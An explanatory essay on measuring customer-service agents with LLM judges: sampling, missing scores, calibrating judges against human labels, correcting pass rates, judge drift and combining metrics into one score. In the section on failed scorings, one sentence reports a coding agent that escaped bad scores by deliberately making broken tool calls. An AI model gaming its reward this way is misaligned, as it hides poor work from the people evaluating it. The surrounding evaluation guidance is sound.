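Lacey also considers a 10% sample too noisy to show whether a new prompt made an agent worse. That is true for an agent with 200 conversations a week, since the sample would have only 20. With the shop's sample of 1,000, a five-point drop would be clear, though a one-point drop could easily be missed. But Splunk's own documentation says that customers with heavy production traffic will most likely want to score only a small sample.

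The shop could combine the approaches. If Haiku judged every conversation and flagged 1,000, Fable could judge those and a random 900 of the rest, for about $235 a week instead of $1,160. The shop could use the random 900 to estimate how often Haiku passes conversations that Fable would fail.

### Unfinished sessions and late outcomes

Some conversations that the shop means to score end up with no score, or get one too early. A judge that scores whole conversations should run only after each one ends, but customers rarely say when they are done. By default, AWS's *SessionConfig* treats a session as complete after 15 minutes without activity, and the shop can set this wait anywhere from one minute to 24 hours. If a customer spends 20 minutes looking for an order number, the judge may score half a conversation and fail the agent for not making a refund it had no chance to make. A longer wait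 reduces this problem but delays every score. The shop could keep the short wait and score a session again if the customer returns.

The quality measure should also include abandoned sessions. Some customers leave because they have what they need, but others leave because the agent isn't helping, and dropping all abandoned sessions could raise the pass rate by excluding these failures.

The shop's complaint scores aren't final for 14 days. Suppose 4% of refund conversations eventually lead to a complaint, and half of these complaints arrive within three days. After three days, only 2% of a week's conversations have led to a complaint, so that week appears to have half the complaint rate of older weeks. If the shop counts every conversation without a complaint as a pass, its latest results will look better than they are. It should mark these conversations as pending until the 14 days are up,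 and compare weeks at the same age, for example by counting only complaints that arrive within three days of the conversation.

### Users who never rate

Some customers may never leave a rating. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 customers rate their conversations, 240 of them with a thumbs-up. The approval rate among raters is 80%, but the rate among all customers could be anywhere from 2.4%, if nobody else was satisfied, to 99.4%, if everybody else was. The true figure is surely not at either extreme, but the ratings alone aren't enough to determine it.

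Weighting by chance of selection doesn't solve this. The shop set the chance that it scored a conversation, but it doesn't know the chance that a customer leaves a rating, which probably depends on how the conversation went. Ratings are still good for finding conversations to read, and a judge can score a random sample that includes customers who left no rating.

### When the scorer fails

Scoring can fail because the judge model's provider is down, the conversation is too long for the model, or the judge's reply contains neither PASS nor FAIL. A failed attempt gives no information about the agent's quality in that conversation, so the shop should record the score as missing and note why.

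Say the shop samples 1,000 conversations and the judge scores 900, of which 810 (90%) pass. If the software records a pass whenever scoring fails, the dashboard shows 91%. If it records a fail, the dashboard shows 81%. Defaults are even more dangerous when scores are used to choose which version of an agent to keep. In one production system, a broken prompt was selected because of a default score.

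Leaving out the 100 conversations is better than inventing scores for them, but the 90% pass rate is right only if they resemble the others. They may well differ, because long conversations are both harder to score and more likely to have gone wrong. If only 60 of the 100 would have passed, the true rate is 87%. The shop should retry the failed scorings, have someone read a few of the conversations that still have no score, and show the number missing beside the pass rate. Leaving runs out of training data can also teach an agent bad habits. When Cursor, which makes a coding agent, left out runs with broken tool calls, its agent could escape a bad score by making a broken call.

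Failed scorings are easy to overlook. AWS doesn't charge for them, so they don't appear on the bill, and Google Cloud writes them to an error log that someone has to check. Grafana's automatic summary labels unavailable results "no data" instead of zero, and distinguishes them from scorers that didn't run.

The records should also distinguish failed scorings from conversations the shop chose not to score. Fiddler's *Evaluator downsampling quick start* describes a product that stores runs outside the sample with an empty list of scorers. If a failed scoring left the same empty list, nobody could tell the two apart. Weighting accounts for the runs the shop deliberately left out, but failures need their own count and alert.

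## Checking the scorers against human judgement and correcting their results

Even if the shop samples fairly and accounts for missing scores, its pass rate still includes the judge's mistakes. To measure those mistakes, people have to label some of the runs the judge has scored. These runs make up a calibration set.

### Collecting the labels

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has published an outline of how it does this for Sidekick, its assistant for merchants. It samples real conversations, asks at least three product experts to label them, and measures how well the experts agree with each other before it compares the judge with them. The invented shop could do the same in five steps:

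1. Draw the runs at random from production, not from those that look suspicious.
2. Give the experts the facts. An expert who saw only the kettle trace would have passed the refund, as the judge did. The expert also needs the rules in force that day and the payment record.
3. Have each expert label alone, without seeing the judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the verdict, and the paper concedes that this pulls people towards it.
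4. Measure how far the experts agree, and discuss the runs on which they don't. Toloka, a labelling company that works for Shopify, traces each disagreement with Shopify's own reviewers to a plain mistake, an ambiguous guideline or a new kind of case. If the guideline is at fault, more labels won't help until somebody rewrites it.
5. Treat the majority label as the truth and compare the judge with it.

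Arawjo (2026) adds in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a team must not improve its judge on the same labels it uses to measure the judge's errors. This rule is easy to break, because even adjusting the instructions after reading a few disagreements makes the judge fit those runs better than new ones. The shop therefore needs two labelled sets, one for improving the judge and one that nobody looks at until the judge is finished.

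### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs that get the same label from two people. It is misleading when most runs are good. If two experts each passed 90 of 100 runs without reading them, they would still agree on about 82, by passing 81 of the same runs and failing one. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

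A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose the shop's two experts each pass 90 of 100 runs, and agree on 86 passes and 6 failures. They agree on 92% of runs, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so their kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A judge that passed every run would agree with either expert 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

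Shopify's first judge for Sidekick had a kappa of 0.02 with human raters, which means their agreement was barely above chance. Shopify raised this to 0.61 by repeatedly rewriting the judge's instructions. Its experts had a kappa of 0.69 with each other, which Shopify treats as the highest a judge could reach. Shopify doesn't say whether it measured the 0.61 on conversations it hadn't used in the rewriting, so agreement on new conversations may be somewhat lower.

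When an agent rarely fails, kappa can be low even though reviewers agree on almost every label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed on 92.6% of their labels, but their kappa was 0.067. Nearly every item was correct, so the agreement expected by chance was almost as high as the observed agreement. If the shop's experts had each marked only four runs as failures, and never the same one, they would still have agreed on 92% of runs, but their kappa would have been slightly below zero. A low kappa can therefore mean that the sample held too few failures to show whether people recognise them. Kappas from samples with very different failure rates aren't comparable.

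Agreement between humans isn't a strict upper limit on a judge's agreement with them either. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts. Their kappa with one another was 0.398, while the judge's kappa with their majority vote was 0.707. This doesn't mean the judge is better than the experts, since a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes and is easier to agree with than any one person. A fair comparison would also measure each expert against the majority of the others.

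Shopify also uses a swap test. For each conversation, it randomly adds either the judge or a person to the group of labellers, and it trusts the judge once it is hard to tell which was added. This is a sensible test of whether the judge's individual verdicts look human. It is less useful for averages, because different people's errors may partly cancel out, while the judge's errors may all be in the same direction.

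High agreement does not make raw scores safe for comparisons, because the few remaining errors can all favour one group. In Arawjo's simulations, biased judges scored groups of equal quality, so a standard test should have found a difference only 5% of the time. With pass-or-fail scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference about 37% of the time in one setting. With five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

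### Correcting the pass rate

The shop needs two rates instead of one measure of agreement. Sensitivity (q₁) is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and specificity (q₀) is the share of bad runs that it fails. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use both rates to correct the pass rate. Their formula comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

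Let θ be the share of runs that are truly good. The judge passes a share q₁ of those, and it wrongly passes a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, which make up 1 − θ of the total. The expected pass rate is therefore:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the shop's judge scores 2,000 runs and passes 82%. On a calibration set of 100 good runs and 100 bad ones, it passes 90 of the good runs, so q₁ is 0.9, and fails 70 of the bad ones, so q₀ is 0.7. The corrected pass rate is (0.82 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.6, or 86.7%.

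The judge makes the agent look worse than it is, even though it passes three bad runs in ten. It also fails a tenth of good runs, and good runs are so common here that these wrongly failed runs outnumber the wrongly passed ones. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when 75% of runs are good. The raw pass rate is too high when the true share of good runs is below 75% and too low when it is above. The raw rate also moves only 0.6 points for each one-point change in the true share.

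### Where the uncertainty comes from

The corrected rate rests on three estimates: the pass rate from n scored runs, the sensitivity from m₁ good labelled runs and the specificity from m₀ bad ones. Each adds to the variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this, or 9.2 points in the example. If the shop ignored the judge's errors, it would report 82% plus or minus 1.7 points, a range that doesn't include the corrected rate. For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues prefer a slightly different interval, which adds imaginary successes and failures to each count. In the example, this interval runs from about 78% to 98%.

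About 86% of the variance comes from the 100 runs labelled good, 9% from the 2,000 scored runs and 5% from the runs labelled bad. Because the scored runs contribute so little, scoring all 10,000 of the week's conversations would narrow the margin only from 9.2 points to 8.8. Narrowing it much further would require more labelled runs.

Dividing the labels differently helps more. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the split that minimises the variance:

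m₁ : m₀ = θ√(q₁(1 − q₁)) : (1 − θ)√(q₀(1 − q₀))

With the shop's numbers, about 162 of the 200 labels should go to good runs and 38 to bad ones, which reduces the margin to 7.9 points. The shop doesn't know these numbers beforehand, so Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first and using the rough estimates to plan the rest.

Nobody knows which runs are good until someone labels them, so if 13.3% of runs are bad, experts would have to read about 750 to find 100 bad ones. A plain random sample of 200 would contain about 173 good runs and 27 bad ones, and its margin would be 8.0 points, almost as small as the best possible. Searching for extra bad runs is still worthwhile when the shop wants to improve the judge, but it would barely reduce this margin. If the shop searches among the runs the judge failed, it will also overestimate the specificity unless it weights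 the runs by their chance of selection.

### A ranking that reverses

Correction matters most when the shop compares two agents. Suppose it tries two versions of the refund agent and labels runs from each.

| | Raw pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 72.7% |
| Version B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 84.6% |

The judge scores version A four points higher than version B, but A is probably about 12 points worse. The judge passes 40% of A's bad runs and only 10% of B's, perhaps because A states its mistakes more confidently. It also fails more of B's good runs than A's.

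With 2,000 scored runs and 100 labels of each kind for each version (400 labels in all), the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. That is just small enough for the shop to be fairly confident that B is better. If the two versions had been five points apart, the same number of labels would not have been enough to tell which was better.

### Whether the judge saves any labels

Once the shop has 200 labels from a random sample, it could ignore the judge and count how many of those runs are good. If the true rate is 86.7%, the margin of error would be 4.7 points, compared with 8.0 for the corrected score. The corrected score is less precise even though it also uses the judge's scores on 2,000 more runs.

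Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than the human labels alone, assuming that the judge can score unlimited runs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the judge to help. At 0.90, the judge helps if the true success rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95 if it is between 6% and 94%. An agent that succeeds on nearly every run therefore needs a more accurate judge. The researchers tested seven judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to improve on the labels alone. On an easier test, AlpacaEval, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

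Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs. On a text benchmark, correcting the checker's results with labels took fewer labels than counting right answers directly for only 6 of the pairs. On a benchmark with images, it never did. The best pair needed about a third fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its results would have taken four times as many labels as a direct count. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a checker that passed every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

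Judging also costs money. In the six favourable pairs, the judge saved more than it cost only if each human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about 9 cents to $21.55. These were multiple-choice questions with known answers, and a judge of refund conversations may do better or worse. A company should make this comparison before assuming that a judge saves human work. A judge can also be useful for other reasons, such as finding bad conversations that a random sample of 200 would miss.

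### Prediction-powered inference

There is a better way to combine the two sources. Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's pass rate on all the runs and subtracts the judge's average error, which it measures on the labelled ones:

θ = (judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs) − (judge's pass rate on labelled runs − human pass rate on labelled runs)

If human reviewers pass 85% of 200 random runs and the judge passes 80% of the same runs, the judge's pass rate is five points too low on those runs. If the judge passes 82% of 2,000 other runs, the corrected pass rate is estimated at 82% + 5% = 87%.

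A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

θ = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

The judge's pass rate was two percentage points lower on the labelled runs than on the others, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than usual. The weight λ sets how much of this difference to add to the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the same result as before, while setting it to 0 removes the judge's influence. Software chooses the value that minimises the variance, which is about 0.43 for a judge like the shop's. The estimate is then 85% + 0.43 × 2%, or 85.9%.

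*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table uses them to show the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the shop's judge and for a better one. It assumes a true rate of 86.7%, with 200 randomly chosen labelled runs and 2,000 others that only the judge has scored.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Both 0.95 |
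|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 4.1 | 3.0 |

With the shop's judge, only PPI++ improves on the labels alone. Arawjo expresses the gain as an effective number of labels:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ²(1 − labels / all runs))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. The shop's judge has a ρ² of 0.28, so the shop's 200 labels are worth about 269. With the better judge, they are worth about 504. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. By this standard, the shop's judge is usable but should be improved.

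*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) gives an example of a judge well below the limit. Recalibrating its scores against workers' ratings removed nearly all the average bias, but so did replacing every score with the same constant, so an unbiased average doesn't show that the judge contributed anything. Using the judge's scores could narrow the estimate by at most about 4%.

### Variance against changes in traffic

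Researchers disagree about which correction to use. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. They prove that, given many runs, even basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than correcting by sensitivity and specificity, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the sensitivity and specificity correction. The wider intervals are almost useless, but the judges were weak and each comparison had only 40 to 50 labels.

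Lee and colleagues correct the results using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They accept a larger variance because this correction can remain valid when the share of good runs changes. It assumes only that the judge is as likely as before to classify a good run as good and a bad run as bad. Prediction-powered inference instead assumes that the labelled runs come from the same traffic as the rest.

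Suppose the shop collected its labels when 86.7% of runs were good, and the true rate has since fallen to 70%. The judge now passes 72% of runs. The correction by sensitivity and specificity gives (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, which is exactly 70%. The basic form of prediction-powered inference gives 76.7%. PPI++ gives 82.4% because it relies most on the old labels, so it misses about three quarters of the drop. It also has the smallest margin of error of the three, but that margin doesn't account for the error caused by using old labels.

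The disagreement is therefore largely about how old the labels are. With a fresh random sample each month, PPI++ is the better choice for that month's figure. Between samples, the shop can use the older sensitivity and specificity to follow changes, with wide error margins, but only while those rates hold. If the drop comes from furniture refunds, and the judge is worse at recognising mistakes in those, every method that uses old labels will be wrong.

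### When correction fails

Some calibration sets are too small to correct a scorer's results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the sensitivity and specificity formula to film recommendations with only three labelled examples of the failure it was looking for. Three of the four corrected failure rates came out below zero, and the paper kept the raw rates as its main result. Arawjo's software gives no corrected statistics from fewer than 15 labels and recommends at least 30 for each agent or version being compared. For a good agent, even 30 runs chosen at random for labelling may include only four bad ones, far too few to estimate specificity.

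Weak judges cause a similar problem because the correction formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is small for them, and this magnifies every error in the other estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this denominator, usually called Youden's J, as a measure of the judge's quality. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. If the shop's judge had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.5, J would be 0.2, and the margin of error with 100 labels of each kind would grow from 9 points to about 41.

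The most dangerous failure in Fiedler's study comes from sharing one calibration set between different models. Sharing halves the labelling needed to compare two models, but it is valid only if the judge makes the same errors on both. When Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

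| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was too poor for any of the correction formulas to fix its results. The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, still with high reported confidence. Separate calibration sets avoided the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the lead threefold.

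A favourable check beforehand doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will work either. On mathematics questions, the judge's J was higher and did not clearly differ between the two models, whose true scores were 0.3 points apart. The correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with their intervals, and making weaker claims when these look bad.

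The shop should therefore measure the judge's accuracy separately on its refund, orders and general-questions agents. A new version of the refund agent also needs its own labels before the shop compares it with the old one, since new instructions can change both the number and the kind of mistakes it makes. A team that tries twenty versions would have to label a lot of runs. It could use the raw scores to choose two or three candidates and label runs only from those, though it may then discard a good version that the judge scores too low.

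Improving the judge is often better than continuing to correct its results. Toloka reports that changing only the instructions of Shopify's judge for customer segmentation (selecting groups of customers) raised its average accuracy across classes from 75% to 89% in a month. If the classes are pass and fail, J rose from 0.50 to 0.78. Toloka sells this service, but its experts labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts, which makes the figure more credible.

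### How often to label again

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied this problem, which they call judge drift, on German and English shopping conversations. They found that rewriting the judge's instructions from recent labels could restore its agreement with people after the mix of conversations changed. They compared rewriting on a fixed schedule, after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 conversations, with rewriting whenever recent errors passed a limit. No timing or rewriting method was best in every setting. The experiments also supplied a correct label for every conversation straight away, which no real company has. After each rewrite, the judge's old sensitivity and specificity no longer apply, so the shop would need new labels to measure them again.

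*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks its judges, which assess short texts explaining why a film or series was recommended. Each week during experiments, people label about 300 of the hundreds of thousands of texts, with at least three raters for each. The sample favours newer titles, where the judges are most likely to go wrong. The team scores the judge and each rater against the majority label, and the system raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater.

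This limit moves with the difficulty of the sample, so the judge isn't penalised in a week when people also struggle. But careless labelling also widens the band and could hide a bad judge, and with only three raters, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. During a five-week test, the judge never fell below the limit. Reading the samples was still useful because raters found confusing texts that met every criterion, which the agreement figures would not have revealed.

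The shop doesn't have time to give 300 runs a week three labels each, which would take 75 hours if a label takes five minutes. It could label 50 random runs a week and pool the last four weeks, which gives 200 recently labelled runs at any time. Three experts could each label ten of the 50, to check that they still agree, and one expert could label the rest. This would take just under six hours a week. Shopify's reviewers similarly check a large share of Toloka's labels at first and a smaller share as agreement holds.

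Some changes call for new labels at once, such as a new judge model, edited judge instructions, a new version of the agent or a change in the refund policy. The judge's supplier may also change the model without notice. For this case, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an anchor set, a fixed set of old runs with human labels that the judge scores again regularly. Because the set is fixed, a lasting shift in its scores suggests that the judge has changed, and the shop should label again before it trusts the correction. An anchor set won't show new kinds of requests, such as customers starting to ask about furniture, so the shop still needs its 50 random runs a week.

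## Combining several scores into one measure

After the shop has corrected each score for the judge's errors, it still has to combine the scores. Suppose it is choosing between two more versions of the refund agent, again called A and B, and has measured four things on each.

| | Resolution | Support by evidence | Tone | Policy | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 93.5% |
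| Version B | 96% | 92% | 98% | 93% | 94.75% |

Resolution is the share of conversations in which the agent solved the customer's problem, and support by evidence is the share in which tool results back every statement the agent made. B has the higher average, but it breaks the refund policy in 70 of every 1,000 conversations, while A breaks it in 10.

The average can help the shop choose between versions of the agent. The shop must decide how many wrong refunds it would accept in return for more solved problems, and combining the scores into a single number lets it set that tradeoff in advance. An engineer deciding what to fix needs the four separate scores.

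### The dispute over a single number

The case for one number comes largely from online experiments, in which a company shows different versions of a website to randomly chosen groups of users. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, argue that an organisation needs an "overall evaluation criterion", a single metric that includes the trade-offs, because a change very often improves one metric and hurts another. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?* quotes Kohavi as saying that the organisation can then make each trade-off once for many experiments. Without such a rule, managers can argue for whichever metric favours the version they already like. Kohavi and Longbotham still recommend computing hundreds of other metrics, which can reveal surprises, but they would base the decision on the single criterion.

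Economists have also argued about whether to combine indicators into a single index for ranking countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes "aggregators", who think a single summary number is meaningful and gets attention, and "non-aggregators", who would choose a good set of indicators but leave them separate because they consider any weighting arbitrary.

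A more practical objection, from hamel.dev, is that people feel good when a weighted score rises from 3.2 to 3.7 but don't know what improved for users. According to the site, a team can still use a simpler single number, the share of examples that pass every check, as long as readers can also see each check's pass rate. Alternatively, the team can report two such shares, one for checks whose failure would block a release and one for checks whose failure it can tolerate.

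The arguments for and against a single score are partly about different kinds of score. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, require that people believe the criterion has a causal effect on long-term goals. For a search engine, Kohavi and Longbotham suggest the number of sessions per user, since people return to a search engine that works. An average of four pass rates can't be assumed to have such a link to what customers do later until somebody checks. The shop probably needs a single number if it compares versions often. For most other purposes, four numbers are few enough to read separately.

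### Five ways to combine scores

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights, which add up to 1. The common rules are:

- Weighted average: w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …
- Weighted geometric mean: s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × …
- Lowest score: min(s₁, s₂, …)
- Pass-all rate: the number of runs that pass every check, divided by the number of runs scored
- Gate followed by an average: no score if the gate fails, otherwise the weighted average of the other scores

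The table applies them to the two versions, with equal weights and a gate that requires a policy pass rate of at least 98%.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Can a strength make up for a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.5% | 94.75% | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric mean | 93.4% | 94.7% | Partly, and less when a score is very low |
| Lowest score | 90% | 92% | No |
| Pass-all rate | 74–90% | 79–92% | Not within a run |
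| Policy gate, then average | 91.7% | Fails | Not for policy, but yes among the other three |

B is ahead under the first three rules, even though two of them are supposed to be strict.

With equal weights, an extra point on tone makes up for a lost point on policy. B scores a total of 11 points higher than A on the other three measures and 6 points lower on policy. A would have the higher average only if a point on policy counted more than 11/6 times as much as a point on any other measure, which means giving policy at least 38% of the total weight.

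The geometric mean penalises uneven scores. In an example from the OECD, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on each. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark on procedural mistakes in conversational agents, uses the geometric mean because the total approaches zero if any part does. But version B's 93% is far from zero, so the geometric mean barely penalises it, however bad a 7% breach rate may be for the shop.

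A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Software often replaces the zero with a small positive number, but the choice of number greatly affects the result. If an agent scores 100, 100, 100 and 0, its geometric mean is 32 when the software replaces the zero with 1, and 10 when it uses 0.01.

*AdaRubric* (2026), a method for scoring agents step by step, recommends using the lowest score as the overall score for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying. This works for steps judged on the same scale, but it works badly for version B, because 93% on policy counts as better than 90% on resolution. HoneyHive, which sells scoring software, also offers a rule that takes the highest score, which would let one good result hide every failure.

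The four pass rates don't determine the pass-all rate. Version A fails 10%, 10%, 5% and 1% of runs on the four checks. If no run fails more than one check, 26% of runs fail something and 74% pass everything. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 10% of runs, and 90% pass everything. Multiplying the four pass rates gives 76%, but this assumes the failures are independent, and an agent that misunderstands a request will probably fail several checks at once. To get the actual rate, the shop has to run all four scorers on the same conversations and count those that pass everything.

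When each check is pass or fail, the geometric mean and the lowest score for a single run are both 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Averaging either one across runs therefore gives the share of runs that pass every check, which may be very different from the result of applying the same rule to the checks' overall pass rates. A weighted average gives the same result whether it is applied to each run first or to the overall pass rates.

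A pass-all rate treats an abrupt reply as being as bad as a wrong refund. It also tends to fall as a team adds scorers. If ten judges each wrongly fail 2% of good runs, and their mistakes are independent, a perfect agent will pass all ten on only about 82% of runs.

### What a policy gate does

The shop can apply a gate to each run or to a whole version. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, applies gates to single tasks. In one task, an agent writes instructions for a milling machine and scores zero if the cutting tool would collide with something or gouge the part, no matter how close the finished shape is to the right one.

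Suppose the shop likewise gives zero to every run that breaks the refund policy, and gives other runs the average of their remaining three checks. If breaches are equally common in good and bad runs, version A scores 90.8% and version B 88.7%. But depending on which runs contain the breaches, A could score from 90.7% to 91.7% and B from 88.3% to 92.7%. A breach lowers the average most when the rest of the run is good, as with the kettle refund. Passing the other checks can't raise the score of a run with a breach, but enough good runs can still offset it in the overall average, so B might score higher than A.

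A gate on the whole version prevents this. If the shop requires a policy pass rate of 98%, version B fails, whatever its other scores are. The shop needs enough runs to apply such a limit fairly. With only 200 runs, an agent whose true rate is 98.5% would fail the gate about 18% of the time. Running the policy check on every refund conversation avoids most of these mistakes.

Some systems cap the total score after a serious failure instead of setting it to zero. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes an index of whether an agent is ready for release, calculated as the geometric mean of scores for behaviour, context, compliance and governance. Bousetouane acknowledges that the geometric mean doesn't deal with critical faults by itself, so he caps the index just below the level needed for approval if the agent has a disqualifying fault, such as a prohibited use. He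 works for the company behind the software that computes the index.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) caps a weighted average at the lowest score among the checks it classes as critical. In one simulated conversation, an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. A benchmark that looked at the outcome gave it full marks, but the paper's tool gave it 85 out of 100. The agent had failed to confirm that the cancellations went through, which is reasonable to mark down. But its score for following the output rules was also 85, because of four minor lapses of style such as remarking that the itinerary "now makes more sense". Those lapses seem to have capped the total at 85. A team that uses caps should keep its list of critical checks short.

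Online experiments use a similar device called a guardrail metric, a measure that a change must not make worse. (hamel.dev uses "guardrail" differently, to mean a blocking check.) Kohavi and Longbotham describe an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing that aimed to raise revenue per user without harming key engagement measures. Adding extra links to adverts raised revenue but harmed engagement and slowed the pages. Showing fewer adverts per search made up for the space the links took. The feature then raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users. The shop could likewise keep version B's better replies and fix its policy breaches before testing it again.

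### Different scales

The four measures are all pass rates, but the shop may want to include response time in seconds or cost in cents. One way to convert them is min-max scaling. When lower values are better, the formula is:

score = (worst value − value) / (worst value − best value)

If the average response time has ranged from 4 to 20 seconds, 8 seconds scores 75% and 12 seconds scores 50%. If an outage then pushes one day's average to 100 seconds, 8 seconds scores 96% and 12 seconds scores 92%, so slowing from 8 to 12 seconds lowers the score by only 4 points instead of 25. The shop can avoid this by choosing fixed limits, such as the fastest time that customers would notice and the slowest they would tolerate. *DialFork* measures errors against those of a trivial baseline, so zero means no better than that baseline.

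Another method subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the score usually varies. If the policy score usually moves by half a point from week to week and the tone score by four points, a half-point change in policy then counts as much as a four-point change in tone. The shop may want this, but the scaling effectively changes the weights. If the shop leaves the percentages unscaled, tone will cause most of the movement in the average.

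### Overlapping scorers and missing scores

Suppose the shop adds a ready-made "faithfulness" judge that fails mostly the same runs as its judge of support by evidence. With five equal weights, support by evidence now makes up 40% of the average instead of 25%, and policy drops from 25% to 20%, even though nobody decided that policy should matter less.

Correlation alone doesn't prove that two scorers measure the same thing. In an OECD example about how ready countries are for online business, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they may be different aspects of adopting the technology. To check, the shop could read the conversations on which its two judges disagree. If most of the disagreements are mistakes by one judge, it should drop that judge or split one weight between the two. A pass-all rate is less sensitive to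 duplicates, since a run that fails two similar checks still counts as one failed run.

Missing scores can also change the total. LangChain's *Composite evaluators* describes a product that can combine scores as a weighted average or a weighted sum. Leaving a score out of the sum has the same effect as scoring it zero. If it is left out of the average, only the other scores count, so a run that passes three checks but has no policy score gets 100%.

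If required evidence is missing, Bousetouane marks the agent as incomplete and caps its score until somebody supplies the evidence. For a pass-all rate, the shop can show the possible range. If 840 of 1,000 runs pass every check, 120 fail at least one, and 40 lack a policy score but pass the rest, the rate is between 84% and 88%. The shop should treat conversations without a refund request separately, because the policy check doesn't apply to them and no score is missing.

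### Setting the weights

The weights in an average determine how many failures of one kind count as much as one failure of another, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. It is therefore better to ask the shop's managers how many failures of one kind they would accept to avoid one of another. Suppose they decide that a policy breach is as bad as five lapses of tone, an unsupported statement as bad as three and an unresolved request as bad as two. With a lapse of tone counted as 1, the four numbers add up to 11, so the weights are 5/11 for policy, 3/11 for support, 2/11 for resolution and 1/11 for tone. With these weights, version A leads by 94.5% to 93.7%.

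Another method is to have several experts each divide 100 points among the measures, then average their answers. The OECD warns that people become inconsistent when there are more than about ten measures. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' real tasks, domain experts help set the weights for each task. Equal weights avoid this work but are still a judgement. In the shop's case, they mean that a wrong refund counts no more than an abrupt reply.

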